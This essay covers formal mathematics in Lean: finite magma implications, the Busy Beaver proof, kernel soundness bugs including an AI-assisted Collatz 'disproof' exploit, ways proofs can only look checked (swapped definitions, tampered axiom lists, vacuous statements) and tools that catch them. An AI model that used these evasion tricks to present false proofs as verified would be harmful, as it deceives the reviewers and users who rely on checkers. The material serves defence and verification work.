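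The participants also asked which implications hold for finite magmas. They found 820 that hold for finite magmas but not for infinite ones, and they settled every other case except one and its mirror image. The open question is whether, in a finite magma, E677 implies E255:

- E677: x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))
- E255: x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x

The participants found an infinite counterexample with a greedy construction. Bolan and colleagues suspect that a finite one exists too. If none does, the implication holds for finite magmas, but the proof may be hard to find, since an implication that is true for finite magmas need not follow from substitutions alone.

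Participants worked on it in the forum thread *FINITE*, which Tao (2024) started. On the morning of 7 December, Jose Brox posted a Prover9 proof that E677 implies E255 if every column of the table contains every element. That afternoon, Matthew Bolan identified the main idea, and six minutes later Tao found that a much weaker assumption was enough. The equation y ◇ x = x only needs a solution y for each x, which means that each element appears in its own column.

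E677 implies that every row of the table contains every element, so in a finite magma no row has repeats. Suppose that y ◇ x = x. Then E677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since y ◇ x = x and row y contains x only once, x ◇ (x ◇ y) = x. Replacing y with x in E677 also gives x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) = x. Row x has no repeats, so these two equations imply y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. Substituting this into y ◇ x = x gives E255.

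A counterexample therefore must be a finite table that satisfies E677 but has an element missing from its own column. Later that day Tao suggested looking for a table with a particularly simple column of this kind, and three minutes later he posted a proof that no such table exists. The day before, Tao had pointed out that one of Bruno Le Floch's ideas combined two incompatible laws, and Le Floch agreed. In Lean-checked projects, people still exchange half-formed ideas and correct each other much as they did in Polymath.

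The *Equation 677* chapter of the project's blueprint proves that no linear model can be a counterexample. In December 2024, Douglas McNeil knew of only four interesting tables that satisfied E677. By January 2026, the participants had found tables of about forty different sizes up to 100, but none was a counterexample. The question was still open in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026).

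Other people have extended the project. The project had identified 96 laws with five uses of the operation that hold in no finite magma with more than one element and were not known to hold in any infinite one. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) constructs infinite magmas for 28 such laws. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) studies what the original laws imply when combined with the associative law. This was easier in one respect, because no implication held only for finite sets.

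### The Busy Beaver Challenge

The project's closest precedent was the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration about Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. Some eventually stop and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the most steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before stopping when it starts with a blank tape.

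The participants proved that this number is 47,176,870 by showing that each of about 180 million machines either stops within that many steps or never stops. They checked parts of this analysis with programs in several languages, and the final formal proof is in Coq, another proof assistant. Some participants are listed only by screen names, such as mxdys and savask, but this mattered little because Coq had checked the proof.

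The Busy Beaver project and the Equational Theories Project both split a large problem into millions of small ones, and no general method can solve every problem of either kind. Partial results were more useful in the Equational Theories Project, which could publish its results for finite magmas with one question still open and the other answers no less useful. A single unresolved Turing machine would have left the Busy Beaver number in doubt, because it might have stopped after running longer than any other machine that stops.

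### Which problems suit a crowd?

The project's problem grew out of a 2023 question on the website MathOverflow about whether any law lies between the associative law and the constant law, E46. The organisers chose the problem because they expected it to suit a large group of contributors. Their success therefore shows that this way of working can work on a well-chosen problem, but it provides little evidence of how often such problems come up.

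Bolan and colleagues think it helped that contributors could work on a few implications without understanding the rest of the project. Contributors also needed only basic algebra to understand the questions. The formal definitions were ready almost immediately, whereas the Freiman–Ruzsa team had spent its first few days deciding how to formalise entropy.

The wide range of difficulty was just as important. A new method that failed on the hardest implications might still settle thousands of easier ones, so contributors could see whether an idea had merit before they tried to improve it. On most research problems, a mathematician may work for years and have nothing to publish unless the whole argument works. Participants could also watch the number of open questions fall, which gave them a shared measure of progress, much as the bound on prime gaps had done in Polymath8.

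The crowd was most valuable for its variety of ideas. Prover9 could have proved all the true implications, and a search through small tables refuted more than 98% of the false ones. An expert in automated proving might have done this much alone in a few weeks, but few people would have known all the methods that the remaining cases required. For instance, the first participants did not know about canonizers, a useful technique for showing that two expressions are different, until a later contributor told them. Lean allowed the organisers to accept such ideas without first becoming experts in each one.

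The features that made the problem suitable for strangers also make similar problems suitable for AI systems. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes a 2026 project on semigroups, which are magmas that satisfy the associative law. For each small semigroup, the researchers wanted either a finite list of laws from which all its other laws follow or a proof that no such list exists. AI agents proposed the lists and wrote the proofs, which Lean checked. The project covered all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements. The researchers chose which semigroups to work on, restarted agents that got stuck and approved the results, using about 1,100 prompts over three months.

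## Can the proof checker be wrong?

The proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, and a separately written checker accepted it too. The Lean developers fixed the bug quickly, but AI systems found several more over the following month. Someone has to construct the input deliberately to trigger these bugs, so they pose little danger to mathematicians checking their own work, but they matter to a project that accepts proofs from strangers.

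### What has to be trusted

If Lean's logical rules allowed a contradiction, even a perfect checker would accept false theorems. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which describes Carneiro's own checker, the rules could allow one only if a mild extension of standard set theory were also inconsistent, which few mathematicians expect.

The kernel's code is more likely to contain a mistake. Nobody had reported a soundness bug in Lean 3, but Carneiro explains that Lean 4's kernel does more. For example, it has built-in arithmetic for very large numbers and handles some complicated kinds of definition itself. These additions introduced soundness bugs.

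The kernel also depends on other software. A compiler turns its code into a program, a runtime manages its memory, and a library called GMP does arithmetic on large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Lean now requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older versions could make it produce unsound results in rare cases.

The tactic `native_decide` runs a compiled calculation and adds the result as an axiom. The Equational Theories Project banned it because it relies on the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a case where the compiled result was wrong. A certain Lean function is defined to return an empty text when asked for a piece of text at an astronomically large position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was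 empty, and by compiled code that it wasn't. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor displayed its usual blue ticks. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed one more than the standard three.

Finally, a faulty memory chip could in principle change the kernel's answer, but the same fault is unlikely to occur on a second machine, so anyone worried about it can run the check again elsewhere.

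### Proofs that only look checked

An invalid proof can look convincing even if the kernel works perfectly. The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for proofs by honest authors, who may make mistakes, and for malicious submissions, which may be designed to deceive the reader. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The list of axioms is enough to reveal a forgotten `sorry` or a new assumption, but code in a submission can tamper with the list's source. Lean compiles the list from its environment, the record of everything it has accepted. Tactics are programs that run in the same process as the kernel, and a dishonest one can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. In a 2023 discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Kevin Buzzard posted a proof of `False`, the statement in Lean that is never true, and its axiom list was empty.

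A tool called leanchecker, formerly lean4checker, replays the project by reading the definitions and proofs from the files that Lean saved and sending them all through the kernel, including any theorem that skipped it the first time. But leanchecker assumes that the saved files are in the right format. Building the project can also run the author's code on the user's computer, and a determined attacker could use that to interfere with any later check.

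Another trick is to change what the theorem is about. Take the Collatz conjecture. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. From 6, for instance, one gets 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose a project asks for a proof of this statement:

```
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

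def run (n : Nat) : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => n
  | k + 1 => step (run n k)

theorem collatz (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : ∃ k, run n k = 1 := by
  sorry
```

Somebody sends back a file with a different first definition:

```
def step (_ : Nat) : Nat := 1

def run (n : Nat) : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => n
  | k + 1 => step (run n k)

theorem collatz (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : ∃ k, run n k = 1 :=
  ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

The theorem has the same name and appearance as before, and its proof is valid and uses no axioms, but `step` now turns every number into 1 immediately. The swap is obvious in a file this short, but a reader could easily miss it in a long file or one that imports its definitions from elsewhere.

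The tool comparator catches such swaps. The user writes the statement in a trusted "challenge" file and gives comparator the submitted "solution". The user's settings, as shown on Lean's package index Reservoir, list the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what the author's code can do to the computer, and exports the results in a plain format. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it then confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, checks the axioms and replays the solution through the kernel. Here it would report that the two versions of `step` differ. If the challenge file itself contains a wrong definition, comparator can't detect the error.

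| Problem | Tool that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| A gap or an additional axiom | The axiom list |
| A theorem that never went through the kernel | leanchecker's replay |
| A changed statement or definition | comparator |
| A bug in Lean's own kernel | An independent checker that runs on the exported proof and doesn't have the same bug |

The last row needs a separate program because the other tools all use Lean's own kernel. Comparator can also run such a program, but this option is off in the settings that Reservoir shows. The main independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

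### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what happened.

The fault was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is one that the author defines by listing the ways to build its members. In this example, a tree is either a leaf or a node that contains another tree with a number attached as a label:

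```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Labelled α label

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled Tree 7 → Tree
```

`Tree` is nested because its own definition uses `Tree` inside another type, `Labelled`. To check it, the kernel makes a special copy of `Labelled` for trees. `Labelled` has one constructor, `mk`, which takes a tree and doesn't use the label, so the 7 doesn't appear in the copy. The kernel checked only the copy, so it didn't check the 7.

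This is harmless in an ordinary file because the elaborator has already checked that 7 is a number. However, a program running inside Lean can send a definition directly to the kernel, with a meaningless expression where the 7 should be. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes the expression that made the exploit work, which tried to take the first component of one type of object from an object of a different type. Once the kernel had treated one type as another in this way, the attacker could derive `False`, from which any statement follows. The exploit also had to get around the kernel's cache of earlier results, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a register of software vulnerabilities, treats this as a way to reach the fault and not as its cause.

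Nanoda checked the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but the older version didn't verify the type name when an expression asked for a component, so it approved this one. The exploit depended on two unrelated mistakes in two programs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find the bug.

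On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz project to a short proof of `False` and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix an hour later, and a corrected version of Lean is dated the same day. Brossard later used the bug to prove 0 = 1 in an older version. The proof's axiom list was empty, and leanchecker's replay accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that comparator could not stop the exploit either. Of the tools in the table, only an up-to-date independent checker would have caught it. But Carneiro's lean4lean, an independent checker, had the same bug because its treatment of inductive types was copied from the official kernel.

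Some people suggested removing the feature that lets programs access the kernel directly. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write Lean's saved files by hand or alter its memory. Removing the feature would also make the kernel's safety depend on the elaborator, which nobody should have to trust.

Brossard was more concerned about software than about mathematics. Some security and aviation standards accept formal proofs as evidence that a program is correct, and a malicious package could use a bug like this to forge that evidence. He recommended rechecking existing proofs with the repaired kernel. The results for mathlib have been reassuring. By late November, 25 of the 36 programs in a public comparison of checkers, including the repaired kernel and nanoda, had accepted a copy of the entire library.

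### The bug hunt

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another soundness bug from the same July as Kumar's. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator.

Daniel Selsam, at OpenAI, then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes by 1 August. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three of them fixed soundness problems, one fixed a possible soundness problem, and two corrected mistakes with no known effect on soundness. One of the three soundness problems, like the Collatz bug, could get past comparator unless the user also ran an independent checker.

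In August, Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. The first involved the test for whether two expressions are equal. The kernel runs this test constantly, so it stored the results to save time. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it also treated A and C as equal, even when the test could not confirm this directly. The result of a test could therefore depend on which expressions the kernel had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this, and nanoda rejected both.

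The second concerned Lean's rule that all proofs of the same statement are equal. You can prove "there is a number below 5" with 0 or with 1, and Lean treats the two proofs as the same. The kernel must therefore not let anyone extract the number from such a proof, or it would follow that 0 = 1. But when the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a statement, it treated it as a non-statement and skipped this restriction. Nanoda also accepted the false proof.

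The last bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object so that it knows when to free the object's memory. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow, get Lean to use memory it had already freed, and turn the error into a proof of `False`. Programs that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were not affected.

In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura predicted that such cases would continue because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". So far, AIs seem to have exploited these bugs only when people asked them to. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean on its own initiative, although he has seen people make it look that way for publicity.

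### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's problems come from its design. Two days after the Collatz bug was reported, he published *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), which makes two related criticisms.

The first is about storing proof terms so that another program can recheck them. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed to do so. He compared the stored proofs to a spare car that one tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, but that doesn't work either when the breakdown comes.

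About half a century ago, Robin Milner developed another way to protect a kernel. In his design, theorems are a special type of data that only the functions carrying out the rules of logic can create, so all other code has to call those functions to get a theorem. Once a theorem exists, the system can discard its proof, which saves a great deal of memory. For comparison, the exported copy of mathlib that the Arena uses is 5.9 GB, and Lean's kernel needs 9.9 GB of memory to check it.

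Paulson's other criticism is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few basic principles and construct inductive types and recursive functions from them. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't lead to a contradiction because it happens outside the kernel. Paulson recommends that anyone whose main concern is soundness use HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

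Paulson's claim about independent checkers was out of date within days. On 1 August, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes in Selsam's first batch, including the bug that could get past comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel. That is the kind of case Paulson had not seen. But these were deliberate tests, and there still seems to be no example of an independent checker exposing a false theorem that people had already accepted. Nanoda also missed one of the August bugs, so a second checker makes an undetected error less likely but can't rule it out.

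Stored proofs also help when the author is a stranger, because a separate program can check the finished proof without running any of the author's code, which may be malicious. Without stored proofs, rechecking a theorem usually means running that code again. Paulson's point about the size of the kernel is harder to answer. The Collatz exploit relied on nested inductive types and needed mistakes in two checkers, both of which had to implement the same complicated rules. The Lean developers appear to accept part of this criticism, since Arthur Adjedj is now simplifying the kernel's logic and working on smaller kernels.

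### Checkers with a proof of their own

Testing can find bugs but can't show that there are none left, so Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false statement. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify every step in set theory as it went along. After a few weeks this version could handle a good part of mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical.

This work produced con-leche, a checker that does not have to justify each step because a general proof covers all of them in advance. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean checker written in Lean with a proof of consistency. The Lean community used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

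The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model matches each type with a set and each expression of that type with a member of the set. True statements correspond to a set with one member and false statements to the empty set. A proof of 2 + 2 = 5 would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one, however it is constructed. This rules out all programming mistakes, known or unknown, that would let a false proof through con-leche's checking algorithm.

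Relying on the proof about con-leche still requires some assumptions, including that the set theory used for the model is consistent and that the proof is valid. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, but an AI system wrote it, so we can't assume it contains no exploit. Other checkers can reduce this worry, and nanoda has also accepted an exported copy of con-leche.

The remaining risk is a bug in the compiler or runtime used to build and run con-leche. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. The Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's compiler, so con-ron would probably reject a false proof that con-leche accepted because of such a bug.

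Carneiro has worked for years on a proof about his own checker, lean4lean. Reservoir lists three separate parts: the checker, a formal description of Lean's logic, and a proof that the checker follows that description. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because it is based on the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. But this similarity also makes the proof more useful. Carneiro would have found the Collatz bug when he tried to verify the code for inductive types, which would have exposed the same fault in the official kernel. In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. By early December, Breitner had heard that AI had finished the part about the logic, but it was not yet published.

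### Running several checkers

The comparison of 36 checkers mentioned above comes from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site. It had only five checkers in February 2026, according to an update by Breitner on the community's chat forum. People have since added more, including some in unlikely languages such as COBOL and TeX. The Arena tests whether each checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, including the Collatz exploit. Anyone writing a new checker can download most of the tests.

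These were the results for the main checkers in late November:

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel (Lean 4.35) | 97 | 150 | None |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 | Did not complete 2 |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 | Wrongly rejected 7 |
| con-leche | 94 | 144 | Did not complete 9 |
| con-ron | 94 | 144 | Did not complete 9 |

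None of the five accepted an invalid proof. The Arena doesn't count unfinished tests as errors, since a checker may decline a proof that uses a feature it doesn't support. But nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, so an independent checker isn't necessarily reliable. The official kernel's perfect score is less impressive because its developers repaired it after learning about many of these bugs.

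Lean 4.35 makes these checks much easier to run. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with leanchecker in a sandbox. Adding `--paranoid` also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. If one checker gives a different result from the others, somebody has to find out why, but they at least know which proof to look at.

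Con-leche can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, so speed is not a problem for a project of that size. But Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long as mathlib, at over 13 million lines, and a project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem has over 50 million. De Moura says the current method for external checkers does not scale to projects this large. His team is working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

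## Does the formal statement say what its author means?

When several independent checkers accept a proof, readers can be confident that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but they still don't know whether it is the theorem its author meant. A checker works only with the code, and what the author meant is in a paper or in somebody's head. Even comparator relies on whoever wrote its trusted copy of the statement to have written it correctly. An AI system can compare the paper with the code, but its opinion can be wrong, just like a human reviewer's.

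### False statements and empty ones

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, includes a faulty Lean version of it. Here is an equivalent statement with a disproof:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

theorem not_fermat : ¬ FermatClaim :=
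  fun h => h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This kind of mistake does limited harm, because nobody can prove the statement and anyone who tries will probably notice why. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

A misstatement that is trivially true is more dangerous. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them all, so the theorem holds for lack of cases. Take the fact that if a sequence repeats every N steps, and no shorter repeat exists, then any other repeat length is a multiple of N. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on repeats every 3 steps, and also every 6 and every 9. Here is a faulty formal version:

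```
theorem shortest_period (f : ℕ → ℕ) (N M : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hper : ∀ x, f (x + N) = f x)
    (hmin : ∀ k < N, ¬ ∀ x, f (x + k) = f x)
    (hM : ∀ x, f (x + M) = f x) : N ∣ M :=
  (hmin 0 hN fun x => rfl).elim
```

The assumption `hmin` is meant to rule out shorter repeats. But it also covers k = 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 steps never changes it. So `hmin` contradicts `hN`, and the proof is a single line that never uses `M`. The same line would prove any conclusion, even `2 + 2 = 5`. The axiom list would show nothing unusual, and every checker would accept the proof. A linter would flag `hper` and `hM` as unused, but such warnings are often harmless.

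*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found this mistake in an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers.

A statement can also be meaningful but weaker than intended, and then even experts may disagree about what was proved. In 2025 Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove a formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online list. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle found a trivial proof of something weaker than Erdős had intended. The formal version came from a public repository of problem statements. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), the paper about that repository, mentions only an unintended extra assumption, which the proof didn't need. Both accounts could be true, since the statement may have been too weak even without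 the extra assumption.

### What a short statement depends on

An expert can read a two-line statement about powers of whole numbers in seconds, but a statement takes much longer to read when it uses ideas that mathlib doesn't yet define. One example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes that polynomial equations describe. Buzzard points to a proposed formal statement of it that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. A mistake in one of the definitions in that code could change what the formal statement means.

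The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and simple groups are the building blocks of all the others. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The published proof is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised it in 24 days in about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

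To know what this code proves, a reader has to know what is on the formal list. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine the statement's meaning. The kernel can check most of the rest. At a minute per line, reading the definitions would take about 93 hours, and checking that each one describes the right group would probably take much longer. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

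### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal AI model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that the papers covered 372 open problems and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

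For some results, it was easy to check whether the formal statement matched the intended one. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error or trickery.

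By 12 November, when Buzzard wrote about the release, around 45% of the papers had some Lean code. OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable, since Buzzard attributes all three retractions to a sign error.

Buzzard also counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code never states the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mathstodon, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

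OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard had the impression that the company published whatever it had while some formalisations were still incomplete. But readers can easily get the wrong idea. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release's results in computer science and related fields, puts a "Lean" badge next to every group of papers that has a formalisation. The badge doesn't show which theorem the code proves. Buzzard had no reason to think the other statements were wrong, but many of them had not been systematically checked.

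### How often are formal statements wrong?

Careful expert review can still miss mistakes in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-month project to formalise the statements, but not the proofs, of the main theorems in 50 recent papers from one of the top mathematics journals. The team wrote the statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth for wrong edge cases and missing assumptions. Three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol, then found mistakes that the experts had missed in 11 of the 50 statements (22%).

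In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needs. One of these theorems gives an upper bound on a probability, and the bound includes the logarithm of a size. If the size is 1, the logarithm makes the bound 0, but the probability is positive. The theorem was obviously not meant to cover that case. Most of the seven omissions were as trivial as this one, but a formal statement that copied them would have been false.

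The team started with the easiest statements, and 36 of the 50 needed no definitions beyond mathlib's, so the error rate could well be higher for harder ones. However, nobody had found another mistake since the release, even though provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the statements by 2 October.

Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, using earlier corrections, manual checks and language models. They found 14 that did not match their sources, which they treat as a lower bound. Seven of these were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and only three were of the dangerous kind, weaker than intended. Half of the 100 were supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of definitions, so the rate for research problems alone may differ.

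They also sorted 291 misstatements that contributors had already fixed across the repository:

| Source of the error | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formaliser misrepresented the source | 140 | The code left out an assumption that was in the text. |
| The formaliser overlooked how Lean represents something | 103 | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zeros beyond its highest power. |
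| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | The source meant "for all large enough N", but the code covered every N from 1. |
| The problem had changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" had dropped out of a condition. |
| The formaliser misread Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket was in the wrong place. |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

No polynomial satisfies the definition in the second row, so any theorem about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would, like `shortest_period`, have been vacuously true.

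Browning and colleagues report a higher count for the same repository, with 511 fixes merged by 2 October 2026. Neither total is an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

The largest audit could detect the fewest kinds of error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers look for risky patterns, such as subtraction of natural numbers or division by something that might be 0, and issue a warning if they can't prove that the risk can't arise. They issued 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they also proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample. Many of the benchmark versions overlap, so the same defect can count several times. Half of the 398 are axiom declarations in one benchmark, ProverBench. FormalMath, the largest of the five, had 141 proven defects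 in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. The true rate is probably higher, because the checkers can't detect when a formal statement omits an assumption from the English text.

### Ways to check a statement

The simplest precaution is to use definitions that experts have already vetted. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Lean community's checklist. Anyone who proves a theorem that mathlib doesn't state is supposed to have a Lean expert confirm the statement. Using fewer definitions also reduces the chance of error. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, describes the risk of misstatement as fairly low because its conjectures mostly involve integers and elementary operations.

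Mathlib lacks definitions needed to state most current research directly. Browning and colleagues reviewed all 207 papers that the *Annals* published from 2020 to mid-2026 and judged that mathlib's definitions could directly express the main theorems of only 40. For 30 others, writing the definitions alone would be a major research project.

People can also pick a mathlib definition that is correct but wrong for their problem. Erdős Problem 274 asks about covering a group exactly with shifted copies of its subgroups. Somebody formalised it using mathlib's `Partition`, which for subgroups only requires the pieces to generate the whole group. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, because 3 − 2 = 1, but they don't cover the integers, because neither set contains 5.

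Another precaution is to prove simple facts that should follow from a definition. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 such tests, and contributors have proved about 98% of them. Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for. The faulty `gap` function, which measured the distance from 3 to 10 as 0, satisfied two properties of a distance, but it would have failed a test that `gap a b = gap b a`. For a theorem's assumptions, the most useful test is to prove that some example satisfies them all. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... should satisfy the assumptions of `shortest_period` with N = 2, and anyone who tried to prove this in Lean would soon discover the problem with k = 0.

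AI provers can carry out a cruder test. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find misstatements.

A second team could also formalise the same theorem independently. In September 2026, two groups announced Lean proofs of the Poincaré conjecture within about a day of each other. The conjecture states that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is topologically a sphere. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes one proof. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which first establishes a version for smooth spaces and then derives the topological version from it.

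It is more useful to compare the two projects' definitions than their final theorems, since any two proved statements are logically equivalent. If Lean can prove that both definitions of a closed three-dimensional space cover exactly the same objects, a mistake in one would have to be in the other. Both could still be wrong, especially if the teams used similar AI models or misread the same textbook.

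Translating the code back into English is quick and can reveal a missing assumption. The translator should not see the original text, which would suggest what the code is supposed to mean. However, the translation can repeat an ambiguity in the original. A natural translation of Buzzard's faulty definition is "for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ". Many mathematicians would accept this as Fermat's Last Theorem, because they don't count 0 as a natural number. To be useful, the translation has to spell out Lean's conventions, such as counting 0 as a natural number.

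Language models can also compare the English and the code directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer would have to check about four warnings to find one real error. The newer models in the *Annals* audit found mistakes in 11 statements after expert review. They could also run Lean and try to prove or disprove special cases, so they didn't have to rely on reading alone.

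People need practice at this too. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, describe a game they used to teach colleagues. A language model writes two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players have to find it.

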